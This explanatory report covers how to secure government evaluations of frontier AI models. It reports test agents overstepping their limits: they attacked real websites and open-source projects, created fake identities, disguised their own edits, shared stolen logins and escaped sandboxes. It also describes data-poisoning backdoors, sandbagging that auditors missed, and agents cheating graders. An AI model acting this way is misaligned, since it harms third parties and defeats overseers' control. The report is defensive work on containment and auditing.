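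Keeping secret work off the office network probably limited the harm in both cases. A testing program that did the same would protect its classified questions, but its office servers might still hold draft reports, schedules and notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards. Patching alone may not end such a breach. In the SharePoint campaign, attackers stole digital keys from some servers. Those keys could let them back in after the owner had installed the patch, so Microsoft advised customers to replace the keys too.

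### Models with hidden triggers

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor that a file scanner won't find, because there is no malicious program to detect. A particular word or situation in the input triggers the backdoor, and the model can then misuse any tools that evaluators have connected to it. If the model passes the evaluation and an agency adopts it, it can misuse the agency's tools in the same way.

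A developer can release such a model without knowing it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that the text created a way around the model's safeguards.

The most direct evidence that this could lead to a break-in comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1 percent of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was a folder name containing a particular company's name, and the planted behavior was a command to download and run an attacker's program.

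The largest model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts containing the trigger. It never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks. Its scores on standard ability tests were about the same as an unpoisoned model's, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

The test counts the attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries, which may make it look more reliable than it is on any single try. A model that obeyed the trigger 8 percent of the time would score about 93 percent. But an agent in daily use gets many tries, and an attacker may need only one to succeed. Using a folder name as the trigger is also worrying for governments, because the name can already exist on the target's computers but not on the tester's. The backdoor could then stay inactive throughout testing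 and activate at the agency that adopts the model.

The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 percent. These models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at that scale. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, the success rate was much lower, at 10.5 percent for the largest model tested.

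More clean training data may not protect a model much against poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

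The backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and planting one that is useful to an attacker seems to be harder. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, with the unusual string as the trigger, the model produced the attacker's command on only 1.4 percent of prompts.

Records of where training data came from would let a developer exclude untrusted sources and trace a problem after someone finds it, but they can't show whether a document from a normally reliable site is poisoned. Reading samples by hand is also very unlikely to reveal poisoning. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up about one part in 600,000 of the data. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing one, assuming all the documents were of similar length. AISI, which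 receives no training information, would also have to trust the developer's account of its data.

### How well audits find backdoors

Microsoft has built a scanner for backdoored models, many of which tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. The scanner searches those fragments for likely triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 poisoned models that had fixed responses to their triggers, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The scanner was less reliable when the planted behavior varied, such as when a model writes insecure code. It also needs the model's weights, so testers who have only a developer's interface can't use it.

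Other methods look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that picked out phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger without activating the backdoor. Such phrases give an auditor a lead but don't prove that a backdoor exists. Simple monitors of a model's internal activity have done well at detecting the moment a backdoor activates. In controlled experiments that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites, they ranked a triggered response as more suspicious than a normal one over 99 percent of the time. Such a monitor could stop an agent before it acts, but it can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

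The TrojAI results are a reason to distrust high scores from backdoor detectors. In one round, where every backdoor worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. Evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case they did roughly as well as guessing. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can pick up accidental weaknesses that look like backdoors and cause false alarms. Even when engineers find a real backdoor, they can't be sure of removing it completely without damaging the model.

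AI agents can do some of the searching. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. These results are less impressive because the investigator had 10 guesses per attempt, but it was an inexpensive model from 2025, so a current one might do better. Even so, an audit like this that found nothing would give a government only weak evidence that a model had no hidden behavior.

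### When a test result is false

An attacker who alters a test result, rather than only stealing it, may lead officials to act on wrong information. If the altered score put a dangerous model below the NSA's threshold, the model would not become a covered frontier model, and the 30-day government review would not apply. Hospitals and power companies might lose the chance to repair their systems before the model's release. The developer might also weaken its safeguards because the government had found little to worry about. Millions of people could then have access to the model while no one was checking whether the result was wrong.

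Tampering isn't always worse than theft, because officials can correct an altered result once they discover the error, but they can't undo the loss of a secret. A false score may also conflict with the developer's own tests and AISI's, which would prompt someone to investigate. But planning for tampering has lagged behind planning for theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that RAND's security levels cover keeping weights secret, and that no equivalent exists for protecting AI systems from tampering.

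Tampering with the scoring is fairly easy to catch if someone looks for it. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, the threshold is 50 percent and a model solves 110 tasks. An attacker who makes the scoring program mark 11 of those successes as failures lowers the score from 55 to 49.5 percent. An official who regraded 20 of the 101 reported failures by hand, chosen at random, would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one altered grade. The official would need the model's original answers, stored where the attacker could not change them.

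Regrading the answers doesn't help if the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find them. It judged only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

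The experiment used only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't show how often real audits would fail. One promising remedy was to train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored its full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. That limitation matters less to a government that mainly wants to know what the model can do. Models that learned to hide their abilities in some other way might be harder to fix.

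Testers can use this remedy only if they can train the model, and that level of access would also let an intruder do lasting damage. The developer could instead run the training on its own servers, using an example that the agency supplies. The agency would have to reveal one of its test questions, but it could leave that question out of the final score.

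## Isolating the testing environment

No audit can yet show that a model has no hidden behavior, so evaluators have to run it where it can do little damage. They usually build a sandbox from several layers, each of which blocks only some ways out. Most layers also make the simulated attack less realistic.

### The layers of a sandbox

The first layer is usually a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that NIST used to run outside code in TrojAI. If an agent deletes files, installs programs or crashes the system, staff can discard the machine and start a new one. Using a virtual machine barely reduces the test's realism, because the agent works on what looks like an ordinary computer. Some testers use containers, which start faster but share the core of the host machine's operating system. A flaw in that core can let a program escape. In March 2026, AISI introduced a benchmark that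 measures how well agents can escape from containers.

A sandbox can also leak information without anyone breaking out of it. In April AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A dishonest developer could train a model to recognize such clues and behave well whenever it found them.

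Network rules control which outside addresses the virtual machine can reach. Under a strict allowlist, the agent can connect only to destinations that the testers have named, which stops it from contacting strangers or sending data to an unknown server. The allowlist also denies the agent resources that a real hacker could use, such as manuals, tools and rented computers abroad, unless the testers thought to allow them. The agent can still get around the list if an allowed destination forwards requests to other sites or lets anyone post a message.

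Each run should also have its own account, which can open only that run's files. Separate accounts stop an agent from reading other companies' tests or leaving files for other agents, and staff can cancel one account without interrupting other runs. Tests lose little realism this way, because evaluators can plant fake credentials inside a simulated network if a test needs the weak passwords and accounts with excessive permissions that attackers find in real companies.

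Running each test on separate hardware protects against flaws in the software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones. An agent that escapes its virtual machine can then reach only its own test, not another developer's model or office email. The main drawback is the expense, but a tester who can afford fewer machines may also give agents less computing power. AISI has found that raising the limits on agents' computing power changes their measured ability, so too little computing power could make a model look weaker than it is.

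Full disconnection from the internet removes the remaining network routes to the outside world. It also reduces realism the most, because the agent can't use any live service or download anything the testers didn't copy in advance. Full disconnection is impossible when a tester uses the developer's interface, because the connection to the company's servers has to stay open. The tester can cut off the machine that carries out the model's commands and pass messages through a separate relay, but then the relay has to be secure. The tester needs a copy of the model's weights to disconnect completely. Even then, the other layers are necessary, because a disconnected government network can hold many secrets besides the test.

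### AISI's incident of July 25–28, 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for agents to attack, with one it already used. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to solve a multi-step hacking challenge on its own. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

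Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are poor predictors of what the models would do elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

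In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and after someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone.

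The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. It acknowledges, however, that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that the agents' malware ran in at least 53 repositories on GitHub, the site where developers share code. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

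On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run, isolated the affected machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. The agents had been acting outside their task since July 25, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It might have taken longer to notice if the agent had sent the data over an ordinary connection.

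No model escaped the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents didn't need to break out to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access. Anthropic also said in its reply that there was "no evidence here of an escape from a secure environment," according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. This is accurate, but the virtual machines protected only AISI from the agents, leaving everyone else unprotected, including the people the agents contacted.

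AISI attributes the behavior partly to the agents' persistence and partly to the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. The institute had thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to respect their operators' intentions. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

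### How OpenAI's failure differed

OpenAI's agents also attacked real organizations in July, but OpenAI had tried to keep them offline. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes hacking tests of several models, mainly a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. The service had an internet connection for downloading packages, and the agents used it to reach the internet themselves.

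The warnings began during training, on May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By May 26 they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and one team at OpenAI saw some of this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. According to the technical report OpenAI published with its account, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

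Agents got out again the next day through a different flaw. On July 9, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package service. Over the next four days, agents combined login details they found exposed online with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI alert on July 19 led the company to stop them, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

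A shared service can let agents bypass several layers of isolation at once. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same login for the package service, so agents that should have been working alone could read each other's notes. Suppose a sandbox has three layers that each stop 90 percent of escape attempts. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, but if one flaw bypasses two of them, one in 100 does. If agents share their discoveries, only one of them needs to succeed. Before the test, OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto a server with no internet connection, but agents would then have had to do without any tool that OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

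A stricter setting could have prevented AISI's incident. OpenAI already had that setting, but its agents broke through it, so the company needed stronger barriers and staff who would stop a test at the first sign of trouble. Tasks that seemed impossible played a part in both incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck might remove some of this pressure.

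A third kind of failure is a simple setup mistake. Anthropic reports four incidents in which it told Claude that a hacking test had no internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected it. The same evaluation partner built all four tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar test that OpenAI ran with the security company Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website and the model attacked the real one. The column also reports that two of the organizations affected in Anthropic's tests noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Governments that use contractors' test environments could easily inherit such a mistake. Evaluators can catch it in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before the test starts.

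### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing around October 1, after completing a first phase of security work with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency.

The institute tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. It also introduced live monitoring that can block actions as well as flag them. The NCSC had pressed for this kind of oversight after the incidents, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned then that detection after the fact would not be enough. AISI also strengthened its sandboxing and redesigned its tests, and it now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

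Live monitoring is hard when a model is supposed to hack. A monitor that looks for malicious commands will constantly flag the model's assigned work, and the model may write out little reasoning for a monitor to read, as AISI found with Astra. Monitoring where commands are sent is easier. If every legitimate target is inside the simulation, any attempt to reach an outside address is suspicious, whatever the command does.

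AISI says that work remains and acknowledges in its incident report that no organization's defenses stay sufficient indefinitely. Unknown flaws are probably the largest remaining risk, because testers can't block a route they don't know exists. AI models can help look for such routes, and earlier in July AISI had described using them to search its research platform for misconfigurations. But such a search would probably not have prevented the July incident, because AISI had granted internet access on purpose.

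The institute planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That review would be a useful check on the institute's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, have already published a separate report on the OpenAI models' behavior.

### Do isolated tests understate what a model can do?

The main objection to strict isolation is that a model may do less in a closed simulation than it would for a real attacker. That was AISI's original reason for allowing internet access. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarizes an article by Ava Callegari, who argues that total isolation can hide important abilities, while a poorly controlled connection endangers people who never agreed to the test. She proposes using simulated networks first, then monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data, and allowing contact with outside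 systems only in exceptional cases.

AISI argues that finer controls can preserve the realism a test needs. It already used such controls in all its evaluations except those on the hacking ranges. AISI (2026) also says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which implies that a more accurate score can't justify exposing the public to an attack.

Some evidence suggests that simulations can bring out the behavior that worried AISI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the original test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked there too. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which insert harmful code into software that other people use, more often than earlier OpenAI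 models had. Both results concern what the models were inclined to do. They don't show whether the attacks would have worked against real people, because a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a human one.

Internet access can also make a score too high, because a model that finds the answers online can pass a hacking test without much hacking ability. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face to look up solutions, and AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July. Testing offline removes this source of error but adds another.

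The importance of the added error depends on how officials use the score. If the NSA runs every model through the same offline test, it can set its threshold for a covered frontier model low enough to allow for the missing tools. The error is more serious when officials treat the score as an estimate of what criminals could do with the model. Officials could reduce the error by giving the agent a large library of tools and copies of common websites, but these take time to build and go out of date.

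### Is the model a new kind of insider?

Pistillo and colleagues compare AI models to insiders, and the comparison fits parts of the July incidents well. AISI's agents used their authorized access for something the institute had not authorized. Because the federal definition of an insider doesn't require intent, an agency could apply it without determining what a model knows. Several defenses against human insiders also apply directly to agents, including least privilege, expiring logins and a rule against approving one's own work.

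Vetting designed for people doesn't work on a model, which has no debts or foreign relatives to investigate and can't lose its job or go to prison. In both incidents, the motive came from the task itself, so a tester looking for warning signs would do better to check whether the task is solvable than to look for something like a grievance. Testers can also put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaves, which a security officer can't do with a person.

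Interviewing the model is less useful. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the targets were part of a simulation. Herald Business quotes a passage from the logs of the original incident in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably real but continued its attack. AISI describes the evidence on what the agent believed as mixed. If a model's explanations are unreliable, a monitor that trusts them may let an attack through because the agent has labeled it a simulation.

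The comparison with human insiders also fails when there are many copies of a model. Human insiders take a risk each time they try to recruit a colleague, but OpenAI's agents shared stolen logins and divided up the work within days. One agent hesitated because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Requiring a second approval from a copy of the same model would add little protection, since both copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

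Calling a model an insider can also lead an agency to overlook decisions made by the people who set up or run tests. AISI chose to allow internet access and set no limits on its use, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. The comparison is more useful for deciding what an agent should be able to reach than for predicting what it will do or assigning responsibility afterward.

### Proposals to require containment

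In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for adding containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill in Congress. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he made the proposal after the Hugging Face break-in and wanted a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

The effect of any such requirement would depend heavily on its wording. A rule that tests must run offline would have changed little at OpenAI, which already meant to keep its agents offline. A rule that a test must stop when agents leave their permitted area could have ended the activity in June, before anyone at Hugging Face was affected. The requirement would also need to cover organizations other than AI developers, since a government institute ran the British test and a contractor built the misconfigured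 ones.

American agencies have so far relied on voluntary guidance. On October 16 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include strict allowlists, a monitored gateway for any necessary connection and, where possible, computers that testers use once and then discard. The agencies also advise testers to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and to confirm that the monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting agents after an incident.

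The practices address several of OpenAI's mistakes, including its restart on July 7, but developers and government testers don't have to follow them. The practices call for voluntary reporting of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, so a company could keep quiet about an embarrassing incident unless another law required it to report. Britain may go further. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government intends to change legislation and introduce new arrangements for responding to AI incidents.

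## Limiting and recording access to models and test data

A sandbox limits what a model can reach during a test, but the people running the test can still open the model, read the questions and export the results. A testing program therefore needs rules about who may do each of these things and a record of who did them.

### The reported American rules

Under the White House's unpublished framework for covered frontier models, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opened them.

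The report does not make clear whether these employees work for the government or the developer. The government seems more likely, in which case the rule protects the developer by limiting how many officials can use an unreleased model. Axios had earlier described the framework as setting out the protections that apply once the government gets access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also commented on a draft, and they would probably have resisted a rule that kept some of their own engineers away from a product they were still finishing.

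Even on that reading, the rule could be weak, because "limited" might mean five people or 200. Officials from several offices take part in each review, and each office needs someone who can open the model. Logging access doesn't limit the number of users, since a program can log 200 as easily as five.

### Published rules for the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has published rules for a comparable problem. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is building a platform where companies and universities can use federal scientific data, AI models and the national laboratories' supercomputers. As under the White House framework, people from several organizations work with valuable material that belongs to someone else. But Genesis is a research program, and its rules mainly protect the government from its partners, while the White House framework has to protect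 developers from the government.

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the mission's founding order, calls for "uniform and stringent" controls on outsiders' access to data and the "highest standards" of vetting for users. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of model contracts for partners, gives more specific rules. Foreign organizations can't take part without a waiver, so a British firm would need one as well as a Chinese firm. Partners must do the work in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. They must also disclose their key staff's foreign connections and outside funding, report most changes within 15 business days, and give advance notice of any change involving a country of concern.

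New key staff need the department's approval before they start. The department can remove someone from the project, restrict their access to data or monitor them more closely if it finds a risk or if a partner fails to make a required disclosure. Partners can't appeal these security reviews, which allows quick decisions but leaves a wrongly excluded researcher with little recourse.

Partners also send the department a list of everyone working on the project, but only once a year. Someone who joined at a random time would wait six months on average to appear on it, while the government has a covered frontier model for at most 30 days. A testing program could instead produce the list daily from its login system. The sample contract is meant for unclassified research, so a classified hacking test would need stricter rules.

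LLNL (2026), a presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the platform's green, yellow and red security zones, in which each group that supplies data keeps control of who can use it. This arrangement would suit AI testing well. Each developer would approve the testers who open its model, and the agency would approve the engineers who see its test questions.

### Who can do what, and for how long

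Least privilege works best when an agency assigns permissions by job rather than by person. In a hacking test, the person who writes the questions doesn't need access to the model, and the person who starts the runs doesn't need to read the questions. Graders need the answers but not the weights. A developer's engineer who repairs a crash needs the error code and perhaps the length of the input that caused it, but not its text. If each job has its own account with only those permissions, someone who steals the engineer's password can see only error codes and perhaps input lengths.

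Limiting each job's permissions causes delays when a job needs more access than expected. Testers in a hurry ask for broad permissions in advance, and their managers tend to agree. Small teams also can't divide the work as finely, because the same person may write the questions, run them and grade the answers. That person could at least use a separate account for each job, so that one stolen login would not give access to everything.

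Hurel and colleagues, whose framework covers private evaluators, make the developer responsible for every technical control they list, including logins that expire automatically and environments that block exports. This makes sense if the developer hosts the test. If a government holds a copy of the model, the agency runs the machines and has to supply those controls. The developer then has to trust the agency's account of them or ask to inspect them.

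Some actions are dangerous enough that nobody should be able to take them alone, such as copying the model's weights, exporting the test questions, changing the scoring program or creating a new administrator. Under two-person approval, one person requests the action and the system shows a second person exactly what it will do. The action goes ahead only if the second person approves it from a separate account, so a lone thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

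Two-person approval fails if the second person doesn't understand the request, as often happened with Microsoft's escorts, or has too many requests to read. Reviewing 200 requests a day at two minutes each would take more than six and a half hours, so the rule is better kept for a few rare actions. For the most valuable items, the two people could come from different organizations. If an agency official and a developer's employee both had to approve any copying of the weights, an insider at either organization couldn't copy them alone.

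Time limits on access shut out people who have moved on to other work, but they don't recover files that someone has already copied. Hurel and colleagues therefore combine expiring logins with contract terms on destroying data and checks for dormant accounts. Destruction is hard to prove, since a tester can delete one copy and keep another. The developer could instead send encrypted weights to a sealed system and allow that system to use the key only during the test. After the test, any remaining encrypted copies would be useless, although someone who broke into the system and copied the decrypted weights would still have them.

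Developer-hosted testing avoids the problem because the weights stay with the developer, but the agency's questions then pass through the company's machines. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention," a promise not to store their prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this option or could check that a company was keeping its promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, were wary of exposing their questions, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's interface.

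A developer has reason to log an evaluator's prompts, because they could reveal that a thief is using the account, but evaluators don't want their prompts logged. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI named non-logging guarantees as one way to protect its tests. The developer could compromise by recording who connected, when, and how much text passed, but not the text. It would then notice if a stolen account suddenly sent 10 times its usual traffic, but not if the thief asked a few questions about nerve agents.

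Showing developers more about how their models are tested could improve the tests. After the group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but their findings would be more independent.

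### Caps on outgoing data

An agency that holds a copy of a model can limit how fast data leaves the system. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, so a thief who used the connection throughout a 30-day test would get about a third of the model.

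A third of a model is probably useless on its own, but a thief inside the system could compress the model before sending it. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding the weights to four bits would shrink the model to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. The thief could then send all of it over the slower connection in 23 days, a week before the test ended. A thief might also find a second, uncapped connection, or walk out with a disk.

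A cap on the total amount of data is safer than a cap on speed. If a test produces 10,000 transcripts of 50 kilobytes each, the agency needs to export half a gigabyte. A limit of one gigabyte for the whole test would leave plenty of room, and a thief who used all of it would get only 0.4 percent of the compressed model. The limit has to be enforced by a device that neither the testers nor the developer's software can reconfigure. Like a cap on speed, a cap on total data would still let small files such as test questions through.

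Tests that look inside a model are harder to fit under a cap. A large model might produce two megabytes of activations for every word fragment it processes, so a record of 1,000 fragments would fill two gigabytes. Researchers can avoid exporting the activations by analyzing them where the model runs and taking away only the results. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented in 2026, proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators such measurements without the raw weights. A controlled outgoing channel would limit how much anyone could extract. The design relies on protected hardware that the paper describes as ready for use, but engineers still have to build and test the interface.

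### How a secure enclave works

The protected hardware is called a secure enclave, a space inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. In principle, a government could use an enclave to run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material.

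Enclaves address what Bucknall and colleagues call a *mutual privacy problem*, in which the evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to keep private. A developer may not need the test questions, but it needs assurance that testers are staying within agreed limits. If it gets that assurance by watching them work, it will see the questions.

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key. A technician at the cloud company who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

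Both sides also need to know what software the enclave is running, because encryption doesn't help if a program inside sends the questions to the developer. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs all the fingerprints with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Each side compares the fingerprints in this signed statement, called an attestation, with those of software it has already examined or had someone else examine, and sends its secrets only if they match.

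In a test, either the agency or the developer rents the machine. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it over an encrypted connection, and the agency uploads its questions and grading code. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. The enclave runs the model on the questions, sends the results to whichever side the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

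Reviewing code is awkward when the code contains trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side hide the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, such as adding numbers, and that none of those operations can send data out of the enclave. A reviewer can't see how the developer combined the operations but can be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't copying the questions.

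### The pilots

OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software for these tests, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the partners used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of a secret model and test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. People spent nearly all of that time preparing and approving the test, while transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

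The pilot showed that two organizations could complete the procedure, but neither risked anything valuable. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which would be a serious leak with a commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues count this exposure and the restriction to simple benchmarking among the pilot's significant limitations. Larger models bring a further risk because they run on many chips at once. An attacker might learn details of the model without breaking the encryption by measuring the timing of messages between the chips, a method called a side-channel attack.

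CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, signed in March 2026, also uses PySyft. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the findings will inform voluntary standards, and the work covers material kept confidential for national security reasons. The announcement's examples concern AI's effects on the workforce and productivity, not weapons or hacking. Because the agreement is with OpenMined, it doesn't commit any AI developer to testing inside an enclave.

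A test with real secrets on both sides followed in August. Google DeepMind announced in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or revealing their prompts to Google. One evaluator, the nonprofit AI auditing research institute AVERI, used questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons. The questions came from a reserve that MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 pilot had not reached the central milestone of protecting both sides' actual secrets.

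The partners' technical paper discloses more than the announcement about what evaluators had to take on trust. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering work to remove, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the software could not check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because the build process uses private signing keys. The test also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

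These weaknesses are more serious because Google both provided the cloud service and owned the model being tested. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against a customer, but here AVERI depended on the company it was hiding its questions from. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions. Still, an intelligence agency with a classified benchmark would want to use its own machine, or one from a company with no interest in the score, and have its own staff verify the attestation.

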